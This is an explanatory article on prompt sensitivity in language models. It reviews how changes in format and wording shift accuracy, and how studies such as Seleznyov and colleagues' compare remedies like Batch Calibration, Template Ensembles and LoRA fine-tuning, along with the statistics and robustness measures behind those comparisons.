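# Comparing methods for making language models less sensitive to prompt format and wording

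## What is prompt sensitivity, and why do the remedies need a common test?

A large language model is a program that takes a user's text, called a prompt, and produces words that are likely to follow it. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the model's answers, or in its accuracy over many questions, when the wording or format of the prompt changes but the task and the correct answer stay the same. Format includes capitalisation, separators, spacing and the numbering of answer options. Researchers have measured the effect in dozens of models since 2023 and have proposed many remedies.

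Here is one question in two formats. The layouts come from Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*; the question is invented.

```
Question: Which planet is closer to the Sun? A) Mars B) Venus Answer:
```

```
QUESTION- Which planet is closer to the Sun?
1.    Mars
2.    Venus
ANSWER-
```

A person would treat these as the same question. A model might give "B" a probability of 52% and "A" 41% after the first version, and so answer correctly. It might then give "2" a probability of 44% and "1" 49% after the second, and so answer wrongly. (These figures are also invented.) The two options were close enough for the layout to change the answer. If the layout shifts answers to many questions in the same direction, the model's score on the whole test changes.

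### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The two versions above contain different tokens, so the model starts from different numbers. It combines the vectors through many layers of arithmetic and uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

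One might expect the layers to bring two prompts with the same meaning closer together, much as an image classifier groups pictures of the same kind of object. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found the opposite. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance between the vectors of two such prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They tied this distance to the answer with an approximate bound. If h₀ and h₁ are the vectors for the two prompts and π(y) is the probability of the correct token y, then

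|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the change in the log probability of the correct answer. The right side is the steepness of that log probability around the first prompt, multiplied by the distance between the two prompts' vectors. A large distance allows a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs, and the approximation is only good when the vectors are close together. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the measured sensitivity fell.

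Research on remedies often uses two ways of adapting a model to a task, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. It is the baseline in most comparisons. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, which changes the weights. Because changing all of them takes a lot of computing resources, many researchers use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 8 trains two matrices that hold 65,536 numbers in total and adds their product to the original.

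There are also two common ways to read off an answer. With probability ranking, the researcher compares the probabilities of the listed options and takes the highest, as in the planet example. The alternative is to let the model write an answer, which a program then compares with the correct one. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token. Scoring written answers is more error-prone, since a model that writes "Venus is closer" where the program expects "2" may get no credit. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring rules like this one, as the title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests.

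### The first measurements

In June 2023 Armen Aghajanyan reported on Twitter that writing answer options as "(A)" instead of "A" had raised an internal model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by 6 to 10 points. Such evidence was anecdotal until Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied the effect systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering, and tested models on 53 tasks. For each task they kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so that only the format differed.

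Their best-known result is an extreme case, a gap of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats with the model LLaMA-2-13B. With ten random formats per task, the median spread (highest minus lowest accuracy over a set of formats) was 7.5 points. In one task, the model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerned. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The format with colons looks normal, yet the model did far worse with it than the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing. The spread persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions).

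In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of wording. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected well over a hundred paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average but raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, by 46.

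More consequentially, Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing a prompt's wording can change how models rank. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first of eleven under one wording and ninth under another. For 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases put the models in mostly opposite orders. These were the most discordant pairs in a very large pool, and two typical wordings agree more closely. But most benchmarks of the time used a single wording for each task, and nobody had checked whether it was typical.

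Models newer than the ones in those studies still have this problem. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models on MMLU questions after replacing words with synonyms. Scores fell by 7.7 points on average, and GPT-5-mini's fell by 9.3.

### Harmless variation and attacks

This section concerns differences in prompts that people introduce without meaning to affect the model's answer. Sclar and colleagues limited their formats to those a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. Research on attacks deals with users who want the model to fail, such as those who write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to draw out material the model is supposed to withhold.

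Sclar and colleagues point out that both lines of work involve finding the prompt on which a model does worst. An attacker can search through any text, including strings that nobody would type by accident, while a study of harmless variation measures how results vary within a set of ordinary prompts fixed in advance. A model's failure rate under attack is therefore poor evidence of how it handles a changed separator, and vice versa.

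The border is not always clear. *PromptRobust* (2023) used attack methods to imitate typos and synonyms, which ordinary users also produce. Conversely, a change intended as harmless may damage the question. Kostić and colleagues rewrote an MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, changing the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a wrong answer to the rewritten item may have little to do with sensitivity in the strict sense. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand and rejected about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another. Format changes are safer in this respect because they leave the words alone.

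### Why separate tests cannot rank the remedies

The simplest remedy would be to find the best format and stick to it. That may be enough for a single product built around one fixed prompt, but the choice does not carry over to other settings. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested 19 models on 30 templates, which are fixed texts with slots where each question goes. When it compared the models' ten best templates, only a few pairs of models shared seven or more, and models from the same family did not always agree. Even for one model, the best template depends on the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the template and the example.

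So researchers have looked for remedies that work whatever the format, and each group has tested its own in its own way:

- **Batch Calibration** corrects each answer option's score by its average score over a batch of questions. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested it mainly on Google's PaLM 2 models and 13 classification tasks, against other correction methods of the same type. They varied the template on one task, using ten templates.
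- **Template Ensembles** ask the same question in several formats and average the probabilities of the options. Voronov and colleagues tested them on open models and four classification datasets, with templates from their own pool.
- **Consistency loss** is a training penalty for giving different output probabilities to two versions of the same prompt. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024), the researchers built it for short user utterances in which the model has to label slots, meaning pieces of information such as a date or a city.
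- **Flip-Flop Consistency** trains a model towards the majority among its own answers to different versions of a prompt. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used 11 datasets with 4 to 15 versions of each prompt.

All four groups report improvements, but their results cannot be ranked against each other. In an invented example, one team tests Method A on a small model by changing separators, and the spread falls from 20 points to 10. Another team tests Method B on a larger model by changing capitalisation, and the spread falls from 6 points to 3.

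| Spread in accuracy points (invented) | First team's test | Second team's test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 6 |
| Method A | 10 | unknown |
| Method B | unknown | 3 |

Both teams can truthfully write that their method halved the spread, but the published numbers don't show which method is better, because neither method's result on the other's test is known. A removed ten points and B left only three, but neither fact is a reason to prefer that method. B might have cut the 20 on the first test to 4, while A left the 6 on the second unchanged, which would make B better on both tests. Or B might have cut the 20 only to 18, while A cut the 6 to 1, which would make A better on both.

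The baseline can also be misleading. Suppose the first team measured its 20 points with no solved examples in the prompt, then added solved examples along with Method A. Some of the improvement would be due to the examples.

Real papers present the same difficulty even when they share a dataset. Zhou and colleagues and Voronov and colleagues both used SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Batch Calibration reduced the standard deviation of PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 0.62 points to 0.15, a cut of about three quarters. Template Ensembles reduced that of Llama 2 13B from 17 points to 9, a cut of a little under half. But Zhou and colleagues varied the solved examples in the prompt, whereas Voronov and colleagues varied the template. The models also differed, and PaLM 2-S's accuracy varied very little to begin with. The larger proportional cut therefore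 doesn't show that calibration works better.

Smaller choices in the set-up also affect how sensitive a model appears. A spread can only grow as a researcher tries more formats, and Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. When they scored the beginning of the model's written answer, 24% of single small edits to a format, such as changing one separator, moved accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 11% under probability ranking.

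Voronov and colleagues found some direct evidence that gains reported in separate tests can disappear. They re-tested two published methods for choosing the solved examples in a prompt. The developers of each method had used only one template, and the two templates were different. Over a range of random templates, one method (z-ICL) gave steadier but lower accuracy than examples picked at random. The other (ITM) raised average accuracy in most cases, but its results still varied widely from template to template. The re-test was not an exact replication, since the random templates may not have included the original ones. Even so, depending on the right template would be a serious weakness in a method. Voronov and colleagues suspect that many reported gains in this field come from a lucky choice of template.

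A common test supplies the missing comparisons between remedies. Seleznyov and colleagues ran several remedies on the same 8 open models and 52 tasks, with the same few-shot baseline. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) did something similar for training methods, which they said had not been systematically compared across different families. With every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance.

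## What makes a comparison of robustness methods fair?

Seleznyov and colleagues tested every method on the same questions and models, which avoids the main problem with comparing results from separate papers. A shared test can still be unfair. The tasks may suit one method, the statistical test may be too weak to detect a difference between two methods, or one method may have labelled data and computing time that the others lack.

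### Tasks, models and prompts

The tasks come from Natural Instructions, a public collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Seleznyov and colleagues adopted the selection criteria of Sclar and colleagues, which required at least 1,000 examples per task. To limit computation, they excluded tasks with instructions longer than 3,000 characters or inputs longer than 2,000. They also removed tasks with a predicted accuracy of 0% for LLaMA-2-7B, an older small model, and took no more than four tasks from any one dataset. Finally, they added socially significant tasks where the selection lacked them and dropped one eligible task because of errors in its labels, which left 52 tasks.

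In all 52 tasks, the model chooses from a list of possible answers. Batch Calibration only works on tasks of this kind, so a test with free-text answers would have excluded it. However, the results don't show how well the methods work for long answers or multi-step reasoning. On a later conference poster, Seleznyov and colleagues added GSM8K-Platinum, a set of mathematics problems that need long written solutions, but they used it to compare ways of choosing the model's next word, not to rank the robustness methods.

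The list of remedies also changed between versions. The preprint of August 2025 has five:

- Batch Calibration.
- Template Ensembles.
- Sensitivity-Aware Decoding, which penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when the input is disturbed.
- LoRA with augmentations, which fine-tunes the model on the same examples in many formats.
- LoRA with a consistency loss.

Seleznyov and colleagues count only four methods in the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and the poster leaves out the consistency loss. Even the preprint puts the results for that loss in an appendix.

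The eight models are Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters (weights), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered 1,000 test questions per task, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is at most 1.6 points. Differences between formats are more precise than this suggests, because every format uses the same questions. A hard question lowers the score under all formats, and the difference between two formats depends only on questions answered correctly under one but not the other.

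Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in each prompt and, like Sclar and colleagues, kept them the same when the format changed, so the result for each task depends on one pair of examples. Voronov and colleagues drew three sets of examples and tested ten random templates with each. They found that the best template for one set was often not the best for another. A different pair of examples might therefore have changed some of Seleznyov and colleagues' results.

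More variety would have required a lot more compute. With 52 tasks, 10 formats and 1,000 questions per task, each model gives 520,000 answers. Eight models give 4.16 million for few-shot prompting alone, and an ensemble of five formats needs five times as many runs. The experiments took about 15,000 GPU-hours, or 20 months on a single GPU. Seleznyov and colleagues used up to 46 GPUs in parallel.

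### How a format is assembled

A format combines six components. Three concern the whole prompt, and three apply only when the prompt lists answer options. The example below uses the invented planet question from earlier.

| Component | Possible values | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Case of field names such as "Question" | 4 | lower case |
| Separator between field name and text | 15 | a hyphen with spaces |
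| Spacing between parts of the prompt | 16 | two hyphens with spaces |
| Numbering of options | 5 | I, II |
| Wrapper around the number | 6 | round brackets |
| Gap between number and option text | 4 | one space |

Putting these choices together gives:

```
question - Which planet is closer to the Sun? -- (I) Mars -- (II) Venus -- answer -
```

Multiplying the numbers in the second column gives 4 × 15 × 16 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 115,200 possible formats. Tasks without listed options use only the first three components, so they have 4 × 15 × 16 = 960 formats. Both counts are upper limits, since some entries in the published list look identical, perhaps because they differ only in the number of spaces. Counting those entries once leaves 65,520 formats for tasks with options.

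Seleznyov and colleagues sampled ten formats, less than 0.01% of the total. The small share hardly matters, because the average of ten random draws is about equally reliable whether the pool holds a thousand formats or a million. But ten is a small number for finding bad formats. The chance of including at least one of the worst 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so on most tasks the test would miss them. This affects a comparison of methods less than a claim about how badly a model can perform, provided that every method is tested on the same ten formats.

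Using a single format would be much worse, since it would favour the models that it happened to suit. Voronov and colleagues also used ten for each set of examples, although their pools contained only 168 to 216 templates. Neither number comes from a calculation of how many are enough. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for estimating how many versions of a prompt a researcher must sample to get meaningful results.

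### The rule for calling a method better

To decide whether a method reduces sensitivity, Seleznyov and colleagues compared its spread on each task with that of few-shot prompting on the same task. For each model this gives 52 differences. They then applied a t-test, which compares the average difference with the amount of scatter around it:

t = d̄ / (s / √52)

Here d̄ is the average reduction in spread and s is the standard deviation of the reductions across tasks. Comparing task by task is a good choice because some tasks are far more sensitive to format than others, and the subtraction removes most of that variation.

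Suppose a method lowers the spread by 2 points on average. (The numbers here and in the rest of this discussion are invented.) If s is 6 points, t is 2.40. With 52 tasks and the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is about 2.01, so the method counts as an improvement. If s is 10 points, t is 1.44, and the result counts as a tie.

A tie leaves open whether the method has an effect. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the method might slightly increase the spread or reduce it by almost five points. Ties in this comparison also don't show that two methods are practically equal. To show that, a researcher would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say one point, and then find that the whole interval lies between −1 and 1.

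A similar mistake is to compare two remedies through their separate results against few-shot prompting. For example, if Method A reduces the spread by 2.0 points and Method B by 1.6, each with a standard error of 0.9, their t-statistics are 2.2 and 1.8, so A counts as an improvement and B as a tie. But the gap between them is only 0.4 points, well within the error, so a claim that A is better than B requires testing them directly against each other.

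#### Related tasks

The 52 tasks are not quite independent, although the formula above treats them as if they were. Up to four may come from the same dataset, and a method that helps with one task may well help with another built from the same texts. If the tasks formed 13 groups of four, and reductions within a group had a correlation of just 0.2, the variance of the average would be 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large. The t of 2.40 would fall to 1.90, and the improvement would become a tie. The true correlations are unknown, so nobody can say how many of the published verdicts would change, but those near the threshold are the least reliable.

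A researcher can deal with this by resampling whole datasets instead of single tasks, or by fitting a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups of related observations. The choice can matter a great deal. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites school mathematics problems from templates. Its developers had reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 open models and analysed the results with a mixed model that grouped answers by question. Under the original prompt format, only half of the models showed a statistically significant change.

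#### Many tests

Comparing four remedies on eight models requires 32 tests. At the 5% level, one would expect 1.6 significant results even if no remedy had any effect, and about half of those would look like improvements. Seleznyov and colleagues don't state a significance level in their text or mention correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.0016.

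This is a good reason to ignore an isolated success on one model, but a much weaker reason to doubt a method that succeeds on many. If a method did nothing and the eight tests were independent, the chance of three or more false improvements would be less than one in a thousand. The tests share tasks, so the real chance is higher, but repeated success across model families is still better evidence than any single p-value here.

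### How the ensembles were drawn

Few-shot prompting has ten results on a task, one accuracy for each of ten formats. An ensemble uses five formats, so its ten results must come from ten different sets of five. Seleznyov and colleagues don't explain how they drew these sets, which matters because ensembles that share formats give similar results for that reason alone.

In the extreme case, all ten ensembles would contain the same five formats, so their results would be identical and the spread would be zero, however sensitive the model is to format. A more plausible procedure is to draw each set of five from the ten formats already in the test, where any two sets share 2.5 formats on average.

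A rough estimate of the effect treats an ensemble's accuracy as the average of its five formats' accuracies, although real ensembles average the probabilities of the answers. If every ensemble used five new formats, averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√5 of its original size, or about 45%. If all the ensembles drew their five formats from the same ten, it would fall to one third. A standard deviation of 6 points would become 2.7 in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

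The fall from 6 to 2.7 is a real benefit of averaging. The remaining 0.7 points would be an artifact of the experiment, and someone who chose five formats from the full range could not expect to get them. Ten non-overlapping ensembles would need 50 formats per task. Until the procedure is known, the size of any reduction from Template Ensembles in this comparison is less certain than its direction.

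### Labels and computing time

The methods also require very different resources. All of them can use the two solved examples in the prompt, but some need much more.

| Method | Further labelled examples | Model runs per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | none | 1 | none |
| Batch Calibration | none | 1 | a batch of unlabelled questions |
| Template Ensembles | none | 5 | several formats |
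| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | none | at least 5 | disturbed copies of the input |
| LoRA with augmentations | up to 1,000 per task | 1, after training | access to the weights |

LoRA has the largest advantage because its training set contained up to 1,000 examples from each of the 52 test tasks. None of them were test questions, but they showed the model what each task requires and how often each answer occurs. If the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the few-shot baseline, the reason may be the varied formats or simply the practice on the tasks.

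*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that low sensitivity in a fine-tuned model doesn't by itself show what fine-tuning changed, because the model may already have been steady. Measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning solves this problem. Seleznyov and colleagues can make that comparison because they also test each model with few-shot prompting, without the extra training. But their methods don't include a LoRA model trained on the same examples in a single format, which would separate the effect of varying the format from the effect of training on the examples.

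Sadrieh and Štefánik included such a control in their comparison of training methods. Their baseline was trained on each dataset with a single template. Training on several templates also means more training steps, so for the two smallest models they added a version of the baseline with five passes through the data, to match the number of steps. They scored answers by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.2 1B, the longer training raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.242, while using one template per batch, the simple multi-template method with the best average results, raised it to 0.363. On Qwen3-0.6B, the corresponding scores were 0.308, 0.354 and 0.449. Extra steps alone could therefore account for about a fifth of the gain on Llama and a third on Qwen, which a comparison without the control would have credited to the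 varied templates.

Two of the methods only work with templates that share the same expected answer, which meant discarding some templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore also trained one of the simpler methods on the reduced set. It performed about as well as on the full set, so the smaller choice of templates probably doesn't explain the two methods' results.

For the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues to be equal in labeled data, the other methods would need the same 1,000 examples per task as fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting could use them to choose better solved examples, or to test ten formats and keep the best. For a company that controls its own prompts, testing formats may be the main alternative to fine-tuning, and it requires no training.

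Computing time needs a similar adjustment. Five runs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B take roughly as much computation as one run of Qwen 2.5 7B. A user who can run an ensemble on the small model could therefore use the larger one instead, and a comparison at equal computation would include both options. Fine-tuning is harder to compare this way because, as Sadrieh and Štefánik point out, it requires computation once, whereas solved examples in the prompt add computation to every question. Repeated runs also add computation to every question, so an ensemble may need less computation than fine-tuning for a thousand questions but more for ten million.

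Zhou and colleagues designed Batch Calibration to need neither labels nor training, but it does need other questions from the same task. These are available in a benchmark with 1,000 questions, but an assistant that receives one unrelated question at a time has no suitable batch.

Researchers often can't compare methods on exactly equal terms, but they can at least give the advantage to the method that their conclusion goes against. Sadrieh and Štefánik did this with few-shot prompting. They took its four examples, with correct answers, from the test tasks, which the trained models had never seen. They also kept the same four examples for a question under every template. Few-shot prompting still scored below the best multi-template training method on all four models, and this result is more convincing because the set-up favoured few-shot prompting.

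### Tuning

Most methods have settings, and a poor choice of settings can make a good method look bad. Seleznyov and colleagues mostly relied on published or default values. They used ensembles of five because Voronov and colleagues had done so. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding, which Lu, Schuff and Gurevych introduced in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023), uses a weight to balance an answer's probability against its penalty. Seleznyov and colleagues set this weight to 0.7, based on the 2023 paper. They also simplified the method, disturbing each input by replacing 15% of its tokens with random ones. A weight chosen for the original version may not suit the simplified one, so a poor result would be weak evidence against the original.

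Seleznyov and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0002, for LoRA on all eight models. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each training step. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried six values for every combination of model and training loss, and the best ones varied widely. For the standard loss, the best value was 0.00005 on Llama 3.1 8B but 0.00001 on Qwen3-8B. Adding a consistency loss raised it to 0.0001 on the Llama model and left it unchanged on the Qwen model. With one shared rate, some of these combinations would have done worse for reasons unrelated to the method. All six values were below 0.0002, but the batch sizes and training data also differed between the two studies, so this doesn't prove that 0.0002 was a bad choice.

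The weight on the consistency loss can matter even more. On Qwen3-0.6B, results were stable for weights from 0.1 to 10, but raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowered the average score from 0.509 to 0.353 and the worst-template score from 0.359 to 0.110. Testing only a weight of 100 would have made the method look harmful.

Even this study did not treat all methods equally. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the consistency weight only on the two small models. For CoIN, a method that trains a model to give similar internal vectors to prompts with the same meaning, they took the settings specific to it from the original paper without tuning them. They acknowledge that a complete search might narrow the gaps they report. It would also have taken a lot of compute, as the study already used about 2,800 GPU-hours.

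## Which number should stand for robustness?

Seleznyov and colleagues judged robustness mainly by spread. Other researchers use other measures, and the choice can change which method comes out ahead.

Suppose a model answers the same questions under k different prompts, and its accuracies are a₁ to aₖ, with average ā. Several common measures need only such accuracies:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
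| Spread | max aⱼ − min aⱼ |
| Standard deviation | √( Σ(aⱼ − ā)² / (k − 1) ) |
| Worst-template score | min aⱼ |
| Performance drop rate | (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy |
| Rank correlation of m models under two prompts | 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is the change in a model's rank |

For example, a model might score 70%, 66%, 64% and 60% accuracy on four prompt templates. (Examples in this section are invented unless they cite a source.) The spread is 10 points, the standard deviation is 4.2 points and the worst-template score is 60%. If 70% is the clean accuracy and 60% is the perturbed accuracy, the drop rate is 14%.

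Performance drop rate comes from *PromptRobust*. It suits typos, where there is an original prompt to compare with. Formats usually have no original, since nothing makes "Question:" more correct than "QUESTION-". The rate can also mislead because it divides the loss by the starting score. A loss of ten points is a drop of 12.5% for a model that starts at 80% and 25% for one that starts at 40%. On a test with two options, where guessing scores 50%, a fall from 60% to 54% is a drop rate of only 10%, although the model has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

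Rank correlation is for comparing models. It is 1 if two prompts put the models in the same order and −1 if they reverse it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ranked six open models before and after perturbing the questions of standard benchmarks. A single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. The correlations are more informative, because that count includes cases where only two neighbours swap places, which leaves the correlation at 0.94. With no solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation but 0.63 after adding blank lines at the beginning and end. For comparison, the correlation would be 0.66 if the top model fell to fourth place and the three below it each moved up one. However, a high rank correlation doesn't mean that the models are robust, since it would still be 1 if all six lost 20 points.

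### Why spread depends on the number of formats

How fast the spread grows with the number of formats depends on how the accuracies are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, statistical theory gives the expected spread:

| Formats tried | Expected spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ |
| 5 | 2.33σ |
| 10 | 3.08σ |
| 20 | 3.73σ |
| 100 | 5.02σ |

Going from five formats to ten therefore adds about a third to the expected spread, without any change in the model.

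Seleznyov and colleagues published both measures for four models on ten of their tasks, so it is possible to check the theory. They calculated each measure task by task and then averaged. In accuracy points, the results under few-shot prompting were:

| Model | Standard deviation | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8 | 19.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
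| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The ratios are close to 3.08. The expected ratio is actually about 3.2 or 3.3, depending on the formula, because a standard deviation calculated from only ten results tends to be slightly low. So on this test, spread and standard deviation give almost the same information.

The match is weaker evidence for a normal distribution than it seems. If nine formats had identical accuracy and the tenth was far worse, the ratio would be 3.16, which is just as good a match. The two cases would give very different results in a larger test. If accuracies were normally distributed, Llama's expected spread would grow from 16 points with ten formats to about 26 with a hundred. If formats had only two possible accuracies, one good and one bad, the spread would stop growing once the test included one bad format.

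Unequal numbers of templates can also distort comparisons between tasks. Sadrieh tested models with 5 templates on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, and 15 on ANLI, where it decides whether one text follows from another. If σ were the same on both, the expected spread would be about 50% larger on ANLI. Worst-template scores would also differ, because the lowest of five normal draws averages 1.16σ below the mean and the lowest of fifteen averages 1.74σ below.

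Chance alone also produces some spread. Suppose that no format is better than any other, but the answers to 10% of the questions change at random with the format. On a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across formats, and the expected spread across ten formats would be 1.5 points. That is small compared with Llama's spread of 16.1 points, but almost half of GPT-4.1's 3.2.

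### How a stable accuracy can hide changing answers

In the table below, 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Question | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

On two of the four questions, whether the user gets a correct answer depends on the prompt. The spread and the standard deviation are still both zero, which makes the model look perfectly robust.

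Romanou and colleagues use a measure that detects this. They split the variance of correctness into one part for the difficulty of the questions and another for the effect of the prompt. Let Yᵢⱼ be the entry for question i under prompt j, pᵢ the average for question i, and p the average of the whole table. Each entry's distance from the overall average has two parts:

Yᵢⱼ − p = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

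Now square both sides and average over the whole table. The cross term, 2(Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ)(pᵢ − p), disappears because the deviations from pᵢ add up to zero for every question. For entries of 0 and 1, the average squared deviation from pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This leaves:

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term, item difficulty, is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second term, the prompt effect, is zero only if every question has the same result under all prompts. In the table, item difficulty is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125 and the prompt effect is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125, so the prompt's share of the variance is 50%.

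Suppose the answers to question C had instead been 1, 0, 1, 0, the same as for question B. The accuracies would be 75%, 25%, 75% and 25%, and the spread would rise from zero to 50 points. The prompt share would still be 50%, because the answers to each question would switch between right and wrong as often as before. So the spread depends on whether the answers to different questions change in the same direction, which does not affect the prompt share.

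#### What Brittlebench found

In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

These shares are of different totals, so they are easy to misread. The total variance of right and wrong answers is p(1 − p), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model with 60% accuracy has a total variance of 0.24, so a prompt share of one half is 0.12. A model with 90% accuracy has a total variance of 0.09, so a share of one quarter is 0.0225. Doubling these figures gives the chance that a question is right under one randomly drawn prompt and wrong under another, which is 24% for the weaker model and 4.5% for the stronger. The stronger model's results therefore change less than a fifth as often, although its prompt share is half as large.

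The prompt share was also above one half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks, so robustness is now the main difference between them. But their calculation splits the variance within each model, so similarity between models can't affect it. Guessing may explain the result, at least for GPQA, because a model that doesn't know the answer may easily switch to a different guess when the prompt changes.

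#### Why the share is an upper bound

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the prompt. The row for this question will still contain both ones and zeros. With many prompts, the formula will give a prompt effect of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, even though the prompt has no effect.

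In general, if rᵢⱼ is the chance of a correct answer to question i under prompt j, a single run per prompt measures:

variance of rᵢⱼ across prompts + average of rᵢⱼ(1 − rᵢⱼ)

Only the first term is due to the prompt. The other comes from randomness between runs and can't be negative, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the prompt's effect. The excess is probably small for Claude Opus 4.5, because Romanou and colleagues ran it at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. Running each prompt several times would allow separate estimates of the two terms.

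The bound applies only to the perturbations in the test. Romanou and colleagues point out that harsher perturbations would automatically raise the share, so their figures can't be compared with figures from a different set of perturbations. The measure also doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another, so the answers may be less stable than the share suggests.

### Templates that suit some questions and not others

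Sadrieh asked how much of the sensitivity on single questions disappears when researchers look only at the average score of each template. The calculation uses two gaps. The local gap is the difference between a question's best and worst score over all templates, averaged over the questions. The global gap is the ordinary spread between the average scores of the best and worst templates. The interaction fraction is then:

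1 − global gap / local gap

In the table above, the local gap is 0.5, because B and C each have a gap of 1 and A and D have none. The global gap is zero, so the fraction is 100%. In the changed version, where B and C are right under the same prompts, both gaps are 0.5 and the fraction is zero.

Sadrieh's figure of 54%, mentioned earlier, is the average of this fraction over 11 datasets and four fine-tuned models. So more than half of the typical gap on a single question came from templates that helped with some questions and hurt with others, and average scores don't show this part of the gap. The fraction was above 70% on ANLI but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. It fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one, and from 57% to 53% between the smaller and larger Llama models.

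The 54% is a ratio of gaps, although the thesis also describes it as a share of variance. The difference matters because a question that fails under one template out of 15 has the same gap as one that fails under seven. More templates also give each question more chances to fail once, which may have raised the figure for ANLI. But this can't fully explain it, since CB, another dataset with 15 templates, averaged only about a third.

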